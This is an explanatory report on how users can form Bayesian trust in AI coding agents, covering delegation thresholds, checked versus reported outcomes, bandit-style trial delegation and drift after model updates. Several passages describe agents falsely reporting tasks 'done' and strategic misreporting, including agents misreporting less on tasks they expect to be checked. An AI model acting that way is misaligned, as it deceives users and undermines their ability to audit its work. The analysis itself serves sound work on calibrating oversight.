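# Bayesian trust in AI agents over repeated use: when trust tracks reliability, and what strategic misreporting does to it

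## What trust in an AI agent is an estimate of

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. It edits files, runs commands, and then reports what it did. People mostly use such agents repeatedly, so they build up a record from which to judge the next piece of work. Under the Bayesian rule for making this judgement, trust is a probability that the user revises as evidence comes in. Whether trust comes to match the agent's actual reliability depends on which evidence the user collects and on whether being trusted changes how the agent behaves.

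A programmer who uses a coding agent all week might check some results herself and accept others because the agent reports them done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which such a report was wrong. The agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code base. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the requested change never arrived. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. If she had relied on the report, she would have recorded a failure as a success. Rerunning the tests would not have revealed the error, because tests of the code do not show where it was pushed.

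### Belief and act

An agent's *reliability*, p, is the share of tasks of a stated kind at which it actually succeeds. *Trust* is the probability the user assigns to the agent succeeding at the next task of that kind. *Delegation* is giving the agent that task.

Ordinary speech and some of the literature conflate the last two. Jøsang, in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, distinguishes them with an example. People at a fire drill may refuse to abseil from a third-floor window on an old, worn rope. In a real fire they would use it, though their estimate of the chance that it breaks has not changed. Jøsang calls this estimate "reliability trust", following the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition of trust as a subjective probability, and calls the willingness to depend on the rope "decision trust". Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, draw a similar distinction between trust as an attitude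 and reliance as a behaviour, and point out that an operator may trust a machine but leave it off because engaging it takes too much effort.

Some papers use "trust" to mean checking less. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) models players who, after a run of cooperation, stop checking their partner every round and check only occasionally. *Trust or Check?* (2026) studies users who face a similar choice about the makers of AI systems. In this report, that choice is a decision about *audits*, which are checks of an outcome that the user chooses to make and that do not depend on the agent's report. A user with high trust may still audit often when audits take little effort, so how often a user audits does not always reflect trust.

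Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object to treating trust as only a probability. They argue that a bare probability omits what people most need to know, such as whether a partner would fail through incompetence or unwillingness, which call for different precautions. This is a good objection to a user who keeps only the number, but it has less force against one who calculates that number from probabilities over the possible explanations and keeps those too, as in the second of the two models below.

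The estimate needs to be for a stated kind of task because an agent's reliability can vary between kinds. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of small bug fixes and 55% of database migrations, and the programmer gives it equal numbers of each. Her record converges on 75%, which is wrong for both. If she sends it mostly migrations next month, its success rate drops even though the agent hasn't changed. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which trust distinguishes between the functions of a system, and Jøsang makes the same point by giving every trust relationship a scope. But a narrower kind has a shorter record, and "migrations of this one database" might have only two entries.

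### How evidence moves trust

Bayes' rule begins with a *prior*, the probabilities that the user gives to the possible states of affairs before the evidence arrives. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be in each of those states. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the products add up to one, gives the *posterior*:

posterior of H = (prior of H × likelihood of the evidence under H) / (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

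Say the programmer thinks that her agent is either a good one, with reliability 0.9, or a mediocre one, with 0.5, and finds the two equally probable. Her trust is the average, 0.7. She delegates a task, checks it, and finds a success. The products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the good agent and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the mediocre one, so the posterior probability of a good agent is 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, and her trust in the next task rises to about 0.76. Had she found a failure, the products would have been 0.05 and 0.25, the probability of a good agent would have fallen to one in six, and trust to about 0.57. The failure moves her further because good agents so rarely fail. After one failure she needs three successes in a row before her trust is back above 0.7. (With only two candidate values the arithmetic is easy; the Beta distribution, which the next section takes up, lets p lie anywhere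 between 0 and 1.)

All of this assumed that she could tell a success from a failure. A *checked outcome* is one that the user has established without relying on the agent's word, and fewer outcomes qualify than one might expect. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that developers rarely write tests before prompting, so the same AI writes both the code and its tests, and the tests are not independent evidence. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote software to verify the answers of other programs. In every faulty case it describes, the software had passed the checks of the agent that wrote it, and the faults were found only through independent review and tougher kinds of testing. Users also differ in how they check. Of the 203 developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) in *From Delegation to Action Approval*,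 63% compared the agent's output with the requirements, 38% relied on automated tests, and about half carefully reviewed most or all of the code. The other half presumably have records that mix checked and unchecked outcomes.

A *reported outcome* is the agent's own account of how the task went. The user can still update her trust with Bayes' rule, but the likelihood is now the probability that the agent reports "done" rather than the probability that it succeeds. To calculate this likelihood, she needs the *misreport rate*, m, which is the probability that the agent reports a failure as a success. An agent that always reports "done" has m = 1, and its reports should not change her trust.

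*Stated confidence* is the chance of success an agent reports before starting a task, such as 90%. It is potentially the most useful of these because it concerns the task at hand, whereas a record describes only how the agent does on tasks of that kind. A user whose trust of 0.9 is perfectly accurate, and who delegates everything, will still delegate the roughly one in ten tasks that fail. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments on people's ability to take an AI's correct advice and refuse its incorrect advice, and stresses that measures of trust do not show whether people have this ability. Stated confidence would help if it distinguished the tasks the agent will complete from those it will fail. But it is also a report by the agent, so the user has to learn how much to rely on it.

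### When delegation pays

How much trust is enough? Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, set the choice out for a software engineer with a sequence of feature requests. A success is worth r to her. She can do the task herself at a cost in effort of e, and then always succeeds, or she can delegate it at a lower cost, c, and the agent may fail. Write t for her trust. Delegating is worth rt − c on average, and doing the task herself is worth r − e, so delegation pays when

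rt − c > r − e, that is, when t > 1 − (e − c)/r.

The right-hand side is the *delegation threshold*. In our running example, a success is worth 10, doing the task oneself costs 4, and delegating costs 1. Doing it oneself yields 6 and delegating yields 10t − 1, so the threshold is 0.7. Delegating saves 3 and a failure forfeits 10, so the user can tolerate a failure rate of three in ten. The agent that was right on 95% of bug fixes and 55% of migrations has an overall record above the threshold, but each delegated migration is worth 4.5 to the user, compared with 6 if she does it herself.

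The threshold rises with the stakes. If success is worth 30 instead of 10, the threshold is 0.9. It is also 0.9 if success is still worth 10 but a failure does damage worth 20, such as deleting a table, because the denominator becomes r plus the damage. If the user working alone succeeds only nine times in ten, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.9 and the threshold drops to 0.6. This last case is close to an older idea that people delegate when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) traces that idea through research on automation.

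The cost c is easy to underestimate, since it includes explaining the task and cleaning up afterwards. Once c reaches e, the threshold reaches 1 and no agent can exceed it. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. In the same survey, 51% held back when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The formula can account for that benefit of doing the work only by lowering e.

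The formula leaves out the evidence that delegation produces. In the model of Arghal and colleagues, the user sees whether the agent succeeds only if she lets it try. The programmer with the 0.9-or-0.5 agent starts exactly on the threshold, so a single failure puts her below it. If she follows the formula, she then stops delegating and never sees the three successes that would bring her back.

### Error and strategy

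False reports have different causes. In another session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent added code to create some missing database tables and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. The tables were not created, because the code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all the instructions did. This looks like an honest error, in which the agent reported what it believed, so far as a program has beliefs. *Strategic misreporting* is false reporting that occurs because it raises the user's trust or the amount she delegates. It need not involve a plan, since training that rewarded confident reports could produce it. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, draws a similar boundary and counts invented citations as error when a model produces them only because it lacks access to the real ones.

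Honest error and gaming can look identical in an agent's output. The *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* project caught many faults but acknowledges that its data "do not tell honest error apart from gaming". To separate them, an experimenter has to control what the system knows and what it stands to gain. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this in a customer-service test. It first asks a neutral question to confirm that the model knows what a customer is entitled to, then has the model act for a company that would rather not pay and records whether it makes false claims. Arghal and colleagues instead give the model its true chance of success, so that a false statement of confidence cannot come from misjudging its own ability.

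The cause of misreports does not affect a single update if the user has the right misreport rate, m, but it affects whether m stays right. An agent that makes honest mistakes has no reason to make fewer of them on tasks its user will check. A strategic agent that can tell which tasks will be checked has reason to misreport less on them, so a rate measured on those tasks would be too low for the others.

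### Two models of the agent

The *standard learning model* is Bayesian updating on a system's successes and failures, treated like tosses of a bent coin. It assumes that the system's reliability is unknown but fixed, that outcomes are independent, and that the user observes each one correctly. A software update can break the first assumption, and unchecked reports can break the last. The model also doesn't allow for an agent that changes its behavior in response to the user.

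The *reputation model*, which comes from game theory, has room for both competence and willingness, as Castelfranchi and Falcone wanted. A game is any situation where what each side gains depends on what the other does, and in a *repeated game* the same parties play many times and can see earlier rounds. The agent has a *type*, a fixed characteristic that the user cannot see. In the version of Arghal and colleagues, the type has two parts, which are whether the agent is more or less able and whether it is honest or strategic. An honest agent reports its true confidence, while a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees over time, and it collects its fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not the work succeeds. The agent's *reputation* is the user's current probabilities over the types, a narrower meaning than Jøsang's, where reputation is the judgement of a whole community.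 A user can have trust of 0.7 in two agents, one because she doubts its ability and the other because she doubts its honesty, and the same failure should change her trust differently in the two cases.

An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for the user and one for the agent, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, and the user's beliefs follow from applying Bayes' rule to the strategy the agent actually uses. Suppose the user believes every confident report. A strategic agent that cares mainly about its current fee then does best by always reporting confidently. If most agents are like this and few of them are able, the user would do better to stop believing them, so these strategies are not an equilibrium. A later section describes the strategies that are.

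How far this fits present systems is open to dispute. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They note that models have shown something like one in controlled settings, and they expect hidden agendas to become more common as agents come to act for other people and firms. Arghal and colleagues argue in effect that nobody has to design the motive, because tuning models on human approval can already induce manipulative behaviour.

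### What it would mean for trust to track reliability

Tomašev and colleagues describe well-calibrated trust as trust aligned with the true capabilities of whoever receives the task. In this sense, trust *tracks reliability* if the user's trust in a particular agent settles at that agent's p as the record grows, whatever p is. Statisticians often use "calibration" to mean something weaker, that the agent succeeds on 70% of all the occasions when a user's trust is 0.7.

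Suppose a user trusts each of a hundred agents at 0.7, when fifty have reliability 0.9 and fifty have 0.5. Her trust matches the average reliability of the group but is off by 0.2 for every agent. In the running example, if she could tell the agents apart, she would delegate to the good ones, for a payoff of 8 per task, and do the rest of the work herself, for a payoff of 6, which averages 7. Because she can't, she averages 6 whether she delegates or not.

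Checking outcomes begins to separate good agents from mediocre ones. After one checked task, trust in a good agent averages about 0.74 and trust in a mediocre one about 0.66, while the average over all hundred stays at 0.7. Bayes' rule guarantees that overall average for any user whose prior matches the actual mix of agents and who has the likelihoods right, however poor her evidence is. Separating the agents also requires what statisticians call *identification*, which means that different values of p produce different data in the long run. If all hundred agents write "done" after every task and she never looks further, her trust in each will still be 0.7 after a thousand reports.

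## Updating trust from checked outcomes

A user who checks every result has the best available evidence about her agent, but she needs a prior before she can update on it. The earlier prior, which allowed only reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, kept the arithmetic easy but gave every other value a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. If the agent actually succeeds at 80% of tasks, her posterior will concentrate on 0.9, because such a record is more probable under 0.9 than under 0.5. After a few hundred tasks, she will be almost certain of the wrong figure. A prior that spreads probability over all values between 0 and 1 avoids this problem.

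### Counting successes and failures

The standard choice is the *Beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), in which the density at each reliability p is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

The parameters a and b are positive, and the mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every reliability is equally plausible, while Beta(4, 1) gives more weight to high values. A Bernoulli trial is an event that succeeds with a fixed probability and otherwise fails, hence the name Beta-Bernoulli model.

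With this prior, Bayes' rule reduces to counting. If the agent's reliability is p, a particular run of s successes and f failures has probability p^s × (1 − p)^f. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood gives p^(a+s−1) × (1 − p)^(b+f−1), which is another Beta distribution, with s added to a and f added to b. So the user picks a and b, adds one to a for each success she has checked and one to b for each failure, and takes the mean:

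trust = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

If she knew p, the chance of success at the next task would be p. She doesn't know p, so she averages it over her posterior, which gives the mean.

Suppose the programmer starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and checks twenty tasks, of which 16 succeeded and 4 failed. Her posterior is Beta(17, 5), and her trust is its mean, 17/22, or 0.77. This is slightly below the 80% she observed because the flat prior, with a mean of 0.5, pulls the estimate down. The standard deviation of a Beta(a, b) distribution is the square root of mean × (1 − mean)/(a + b + 1), which here is about 0.09. There is roughly a one-in-five chance that the agent's reliability is below 0.7 and that she would do better working alone. This uncertainty doesn't affect her choice for the next task taken by itself. The expected payoff from delegating is 10p − 1, which is linear in p, so its average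 depends only on the mean. That average is 6.7, compared with 6 for working alone, so delegating is better. The uncertainty does matter when she decides whether to gather more evidence.

Many systems for rating strangers online are based on the same count. Jøsang and Ismail proposed it for electronic markets in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). Under their system, a seller with seven good transactions and one bad one would have an expected success rate of 8/10. Two of their extensions also apply to AI agents. A half-finished task can add 0.5 to both the success count and the failure count, and users can combine their records by adding the counts, provided that no outcome is counted twice.

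Colleagues who pool their experience should exchange counts of an agent's successes and failures rather than levels of trust. In an experiment reported in *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), 15 pairs of people each worked with two drones, and the partners told each other a single trust rating after every session. The ratings influenced the partners, since a model that included them predicted people's trust better than one based only on their own experience. But a rating of 0.8 may rest on three tasks or three hundred, and the listener can't tell which. It may also partly repeat an opinion that the listener gave her partner earlier.

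### How strong a prior to choose

The formula for trust is a weighted average. With n checked tasks,

trust = w × (prior mean) + (1 − w) × (observed success rate), where w = (a + b)/(a + b + n).

The sum a + b is the strength of the prior, which the user can think of as a number of imaginary tasks she has already seen. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* calls this strength "stickiness". In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) instead treat Beta(a, b), for whole numbers a and b, as the belief of a user who started from the flat prior and then saw a + b − 2 outcomes. A user with a Beta(4, 1) prior then behaves as if she had seen three successes and no failures, which is a strong assumption about an agent she has never used.

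The best source for the prior's mean and strength is the record of similar agents on similar tasks. If earlier agents had an average reliability of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between them, the matching strength is 0.75 × 0.25/0.1² − 1, or about 18, which gives roughly Beta(13.5, 4.5). If the standard deviation were 0.2, the strength would drop to about 4. Short records exaggerate the variation between agents, since some of it is luck, so the true strength would be somewhat higher than this formula gives. A vendor's benchmark score can inform the prior mean, but it measures success at somebody else's tasks, so a careful user would give it as much weight as results from a handful of her own tasks.

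A strong prior does the most harm when it is wrong. If the programmer starts from Beta(25, 25), her trust after 16 successes and 4 failures is only 0.59, compared with 0.80 if she starts from Beta(4, 1), and she would keep doing the work herself.

### How fast trust converges

Subtracting p from both sides of the weighted average splits the error in trust into two parts:

trust − p = w × (prior mean − p) + (1 − w) × (observed success rate − p).

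The part that contains the prior mean is the *prior bias*, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n because w does. The part that contains the observed rate is the *sampling noise*. It comes from which tasks happen to be in the record, and its typical size is close to the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Both parts approach zero as n grows, so trust converges on p, whatever p is.

For an agent with p = 0.9 and a user who starts from the flat prior, the prior bias after 20 tasks is −0.04 and the noise is about 0.06 in either direction. After 200 tasks they are −0.004 and 0.02, so the prior has little effect. A user who starts from Beta(25, 25) still has a bias of −0.08 after 200 tasks. Even if she delegates regardless of how much she trusts the agent, she will need about 50 tasks before her trust passes 0.7.

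Once the prior has little effect on her trust, only sampling noise determines how many outcomes she needs to check. She needs roughly n = 3.84 × p(1 − p)/d² checked outcomes for her trust to fall within a margin d of the agent's reliability, p, about 95% of the time.

| Reliability | Within 0.10 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 320 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 250 | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 140 | 860 |

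Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Few individual users will ever estimate an agent's reliability to within two percentage points, but most don't need to. The programmer only needs to know whether her agent's reliability is above 0.7. This is harder to tell when the reliability is close to 0.7, but a wrong decision then matters less. For an agent with p = 0.9, about ten tasks will usually be enough. An agent with p = 0.75 might take three hundred, but a wrong decision about that agent loses her only 0.5 per task, because delegating yields 6.5 and doing the task herself yields 6.

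These figures assume independent outcomes. If ten tasks in a row fail because the agent lacks the same password, she learns little about the agent, and the ten failures should count as closer to one.

They also assume that she gives a success and a failure equal weight. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a Beta model to people's stated trust in drones and let each person add one amount for a success and a different amount for a failure. Trust in this model always settles down, but it settles at

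p × u / (p × u + (1 − p) × v),

where u is the weight of a success and v the weight of a failure. With weights of 20 and 50, which they use as an illustration, trust in an agent with p = 0.8 converges on 0.62. In the running example, such a user would never delegate steadily to any agent with a reliability below about 0.85. (How people actually weigh failures is a matter for the next section.) It can seem prudent to count a failure twice because failures hurt more, but the harm belongs in the delegation threshold. If she also puts it into the count, she allows for it twice and stops estimating p.

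### When one failure ends the record

According to Banihashem and colleagues, beliefs about an option converge on its true average if people choose it infinitely often; otherwise, the information eventually stops coming. A user who starts from the flat prior has a trust of 0.5, which doesn't meet the delegation threshold. If she follows the threshold, she never delegates and her record stays empty. The programmer with 16 successes and 4 failures must therefore have had some reason to delegate besides the payoff of the next task.

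Suppose instead that she begins with Beta(4, 1), so her trust is 0.8 and she delegates. If the first task fails, her posterior is Beta(4, 2), her trust falls to 0.67, and she goes back to doing the work herself. An agent with p = 0.9 fails the first task 10% of the time. Including those who stop after later failures, about 14% of users with such an agent will give it up at some point, assuming they continue when trust is exactly 0.7. Each of them then earns 6 per task instead of 8 for as long as she follows the rule.

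If the same user instead has a bad agent, with p = 0.5, her initial trust is too high by 0.3, but she acts on that trust by delegating tasks, and sees failures. Half of such users stop after the first task, and three-quarters have stopped by the fourth. Excess trust leads users to delegate, which produces the evidence that corrects it, whereas users whose trust is too low don't delegate, so they get no evidence to correct it. Users who stop using the bad agent never learn that p is 0.5, and their trust stays where it was when they stopped, perhaps at 0.67. This error does them no harm because stopping was the right decision.

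Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Researchers have since used it to explain, among other things, why people underestimate how trustworthy strangers are. The effect can occur even when people keep sampling after bad results. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples an option twice, where payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The learner takes ten more samples if the first two averaged above zero, but only one more if they didn't. The first two samples therefore make up one-sixth of the final average when they are good and two-thirds when they are bad. The final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time.

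Bayes' rule improves on that learner's plain average in one respect. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' trust is still right on average, as in the example of the hundred agents, when their beliefs affect how much they sample. But when payoffs and the prior are both normally distributed, and learners sample more after a good start, most of them end up with beliefs below the prior mean. A minority with high beliefs offsets them in the average.

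In our example, the programmer who stops at Beta(4, 2) is right to put the agent's probability of success at 0.67, given her prior and one failure, because her reason for stopping does not distort the outcomes she has seen. Yet under Beta(4, 2) there is a 47% chance that the agent's reliability is above 0.7. If the prior is accurate, nearly half of the users who quit after a failure on the first task gave up an agent worth using. A sign of this problem is a trust level just below the threshold that rests on a handful of outcomes, with no new ones recorded for months.

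### What trial delegation buys

Whether she should have quit depends on how many tasks lie ahead. If there is only one, she should do it herself, which yields 6, because delegating at a trust of 2/3 yields an expected 5.67. If there are more, she gives up 0.33 by delegating the next one but learns more about the agent's reliability. With probability 2/3 the agent succeeds, her trust rises to 5/7, and each later task she delegates yields an expected 6.14, which is 0.14 more than doing it herself. Before the attempt, the expected gain is therefore about 0.095 per later task, so one more attempt is worthwhile if at least four tasks will follow it. This calculation undervalues the attempt, because she can keep learning after it.

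Starting from the flat prior means a larger expected loss. The first trial has an expected loss of 2, and even a success raises trust only to 0.67. Suppose the programmer plans to try the agent twice, stopping if the first attempt fails, and to keep delegating only if both succeed. The expected loss from the trials is 2.17. She has a one-in-three chance of reaching a trust of 0.75, with an expected gain of 0.5 on every later task. The plan breaks even at thirteen later tasks, which a daily user of a coding agent may well complete in a week.

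Problems like this are called *multi-armed bandit* problems, after slot machines whose payoffs a gambler can learn only by playing. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, describe the classic solution, the Gittins index. An option's index is the highest ratio of expected successes to expected attempts that any rule for when to stop trying it can achieve, with later successes and attempts discounted. In effect, the index is the option's expected success rate plus a bonus for what one would learn by trying it.

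For the programmer, doing the task herself is worth as much as using an agent she knows succeeds 70% of the time, so she should delegate whenever the index exceeds 0.7. If each task counts for 10% less than the one before, the index of Beta(4, 2) is about 0.75, so she should keep delegating after the first failure. She would stop this early only if the second task also failed. An agent with p = 0.9 fails both tasks 1% of the time, compared with 10% for the first task alone. Even the flat prior, whose mean is 0.5, has an index slightly above 0.7.

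Planning ahead makes wrongful abandonment rarer but doesn't eliminate it. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can learn only by charging different prices. He showed that even a seller who experiments optimally may settle on the wrong price for good, because at some point another experiment costs more than it is worth. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses (2019)*, a survey, notes that this incomplete learning is optimal only for someone who discounts the future. If a user values the thousandth task as much as the next one, the best policy eventually finds the better option.

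Users can also hand over part of a task, and in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2012) give conditions under which this graded choice can stop them from learning how reliable the agent is. If the programmer gives the agent smaller and smaller pieces of work as her trust sinks, each outcome reveals less than the one before. Her belief can then keep approaching the level at which she hands over nothing, and never recover. Loertscher and McLennan prove that this can happen under an optimal policy, even to someone who puts some value on experimenting, as long as she cares much more about the present than the future. Trust can therefore fail to track reliability even when the user is rational.

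The problem also arises between two agents. Say the user's prior gives agent A an average reliability of 0.8 and agent B 0.6, and she always picks the one she trusts more. Banihashem and colleagues show that the probability that she never tries B is at least 0.2, the gap between the two averages, even though B is sometimes the better agent. The gap in her trust starts at 0.2, and Bayes' rule keeps its expected value there. She tries B only if the gap falls to zero or below. Since the gap can't exceed 1, its expected value can stay at 0.2 only if there is at least a 20% chance that she never tries B. They also find that a team sharing one record can mostly avoid this if even a small fraction of its members are optimists, who judge each agent by the upper end of what the evidence allows. The optimists keep trying the neglected agent, and everyone else learns from the results.

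A user with ten similar tasks this afternoon has a reason to experiment on the first, but this incentive doesn't guarantee enough experimentation. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies this case, with repeated use of an AI as one of its motivating examples. The users in its model have Beta priors, see everyone's past outcomes, and plan optimally within a short burst of tasks but not beyond it. For any fixed length of burst, there is a positive chance that the users as a group give up on the better option after a few tries, and the total loss then grows in proportion to time. Users should therefore plan trials over the whole period they expect to use the agent, rather than experiment only when it helps with the current burst of tasks.

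The programmer gives up much less by testing the agent on low-value tasks. If a success is worth 5 instead of 10, and the effort required is the same, the delegation threshold is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Even after her trust has fallen to 0.67, she should delegate those tasks for their own sake, and she gets evidence about the agent as well. If there are no low-value tasks, she can do the work herself and have the agent attempt it too. This lowers her payoff by 1, plus the effort of comparing the results, but carries no risk of failure. It is better than delegating when trust is below 0.6. In either case, the outcomes help only if the agent is as reliable on the trial tasks as on those she cares about, and an agent that gains from being trusted may have reason to perform differently on the two.

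### When the system changes

The provider of an AI agent can replace the underlying model overnight, leaving the user with a record of the old model's performance. The longer that record, the more slowly her trust adjusts to the new model. Suppose an agent has had a reliability of 0.9 for 200 tasks, so that a programmer who started from a flat prior now has trust close to 0.9, and then an update lowers its reliability to 0.6. If outcomes arrive at the expected rate, her trust will take about 400 more tasks to fall below the threshold, at a loss of 1 on each.

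The usual remedy is to discount old outcomes. Before adding each new result, the user multiplies her counts of past successes and failures by a number slightly below one, which Jøsang and Ismail call a forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.95, an outcome from twenty tasks ago has about a third of the weight of the latest one, and the whole record never weighs more than 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, new outcomes. With this discounting, trust would fall below 0.7 about 18 tasks after the same update, instead of 400.

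Discounting old outcomes makes the user's trust permanently noisy. Without discounting, her trust in an unchanging agent with p = 0.8 would typically be within about 0.01 of the truth after a thousand tasks. With a discount factor of 0.95, it keeps varying by about 0.06 in either direction, and is below 0.7 roughly a tenth of the time by chance. Faster forgetting makes the noise worse. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, work through a factor of 0.5. After five successes and then one failure, a user who forgets nothing has a trust of 0.75, while one who halves her counts each time has a trust of about 0.5.

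How quickly to discount old outcomes depends on how often the system's behaviour changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that sets the discount factor at 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of tasks over which behaviour stays the same. They point out that nobody had said how to estimate m. They prefer to model the system as moving between hidden states, each with its own success rate, and they use such a model to calculate the error in simple discounting. Discounting works best when the states last a long time.

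Providers of commercial agents often announce new versions, so users can discount their old records once, on that date, which works better than continual forgetting. If the programmer shrinks her 180 successes and 20 failures to 9 and 1 when the update arrives, her trust will cross the threshold after about 16 tasks at the new reliability, and her estimate will become less noisy as the new record grows. If a change is unannounced, she can look for it by comparing recent results with older ones. An agent whose reliability was still 0.9 would fail five or more times in twenty tasks only about 4% of the time, so that many failures is a reason to suspect a change, though not proof of one.

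An improvement is harder to notice, because a user who gave up on last year's version is no longer delegating and so has no record of how the new one performs. Forgetting can help if she discounts old outcomes by the time elapsed rather than by the number of tasks since. The programmer who stopped at Beta(4, 2) has seen the agent fail once. If that failure loses 5% of its weight every week, her trust drifts back towards the prior mean of 0.8 and passes the threshold of 0.7 in the seventh week, when she tries again. This works only because her prior mean was above the threshold. With a flat prior, forgetting would take her trust back to 0.5, and she would need to run a deliberate trial.

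### When one record covers different tasks

In a hypothetical set of 100 checked tasks, 80 are easy and 20 are hard. The agent succeeds at 72 of the easy tasks (90%) and 8 of the hard ones (40%). As with the bug fixes and migrations, the pooled success rate, here 80%, doesn't match the agent's reliability on either kind of task. A user who relies on the pooled rate delegates everything and earns 8 on each easy task and 3 on each hard one, an average of 7. If she kept a separate record for each kind, she would delegate the easy tasks, do the hard ones herself, and average 7.6.

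Pooling easy and hard tasks can also rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose a rival agent succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, which beats the weaker agent on both, but the user has given it 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. Its overall success rate is 59%, against 80% for the weaker agent. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can mislead any user who sends her hardest problems to the model she thinks is best.

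Users can easily carry too much trust from one kind of task to another with general-purpose assistants, because they use the same interface for everything. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tests this with a single simulated assistant that checks grammar, plans travel and answers questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each. The experimenters chose accuracies typical of each domain, so the study provides evidence about users, not about how much real systems' accuracy varies across tasks. They treat starting afresh with each new task as rational, which would be right only if success at one kind of task carried no information about another. If agents that are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning travel, a Bayesian user should carry over some of her trust.

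The strength of the prior determines how much of the easy record carries over to hard tasks. If the programmer simply adds the hard tasks to the record of 80 easy ones, her trust is still 0.79 after all 20 hard tasks. Starting the hard tasks from a flat prior gives 0.41, but this ignores any evidence from the easy tasks, and after only two or three hard tasks her estimate would be mostly noise. She can instead give the hard tasks a prior with the mean of the easy record but a low strength, such as Beta(4.5, 0.5), which has a strength of 5. After five hard tasks with two successes, her trust in the agent for hard work is then 0.65, and she stops delegating it. The prior's strength should reflect how much reliability has varied between kinds of task in the past, just as the prior for a new agent reflects how much agents have varied.

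Failures that cluster, say in one language or one part of the code, are signs that a record needs splitting, as is a success rate that changes with the mix of work. The user can split the record only by features she can see before delegating, because difficulty discovered during a task can't help her decide whether to delegate it. One such feature is how hard a task looks to her, which may also affect whether she delegates it. If she delegates only the tasks that look easy, a trust of 0.9 based on them is little evidence of how the agent would do on the others. Noting how hard each task looked beforehand takes little effort and lets her divide the record later, which she can't do with only a pair of totals.

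## How closely people follow the Bayesian rule

Most users judge an agent by a running impression rather than a tally of its successes and failures. Researchers who compared these impressions with the Beta-Bernoulli rule found that trust tends to move in the right direction after each outcome, but by less than the rule requires. In some studies, failures also moved trust more than successes did. People who update slowly can still arrive at the agent's true reliability, but those who give failures extra weight end up underestimating it.

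### Half the Bayesian step

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* tests the rule directly in an experiment with 240 US adults. Each participant did ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images, for 7,200 trials in total. The simulated assistant was scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images, and the order of the tasks varied. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. Either way, they then saw its answer next to the correct one and stated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right next time. Participants who didn't delegate therefore still got new evidence about the assistant, unlike the programmer at Beta(4, 2).

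To calculate how much a Bayesian's trust would have changed, the experimenters needed the strength of each participant's prior. People can't easily state this, so before each task the experimenters asked participants for their current trust and what it would be if the next answer were correct or incorrect. For a Beta(a, b) prior, the last two numbers differ by 1/(a + b + 1). A participant who says 60, 64 and 54 has a gap of 0.10, so her prior has a strength of 9 and must be Beta(5.4, 3.6). The experimenters could then use this prior and the outcomes she saw to calculate how a Bayesian's trust would have changed after each task, and compare those changes with hers.

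On average, participants changed their trust about half as much as Bayes' rule calls for. The slope of their actual changes against the Bayesian ones was 0.52 when the experimenters kept only the hypothetical answers that passed their strictest checks, and 0.47 to 0.49 under looser rules. The participant in the example would raise her trust by about 2 points after a first success, where Bayes' rule calls for 4.

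This benchmark relies on people's forecasts of their own reactions. If that participant's prior really had a strength of 19, a rise of 2 points would be correct, and her only mistake would be overestimating her reaction to one success. Some participants gave hypothetical answers that fit no Beta distribution. The experimenters assumed a strength for many of these participants, and the slope stayed close to one half whether they assumed 5, 10 or 20.

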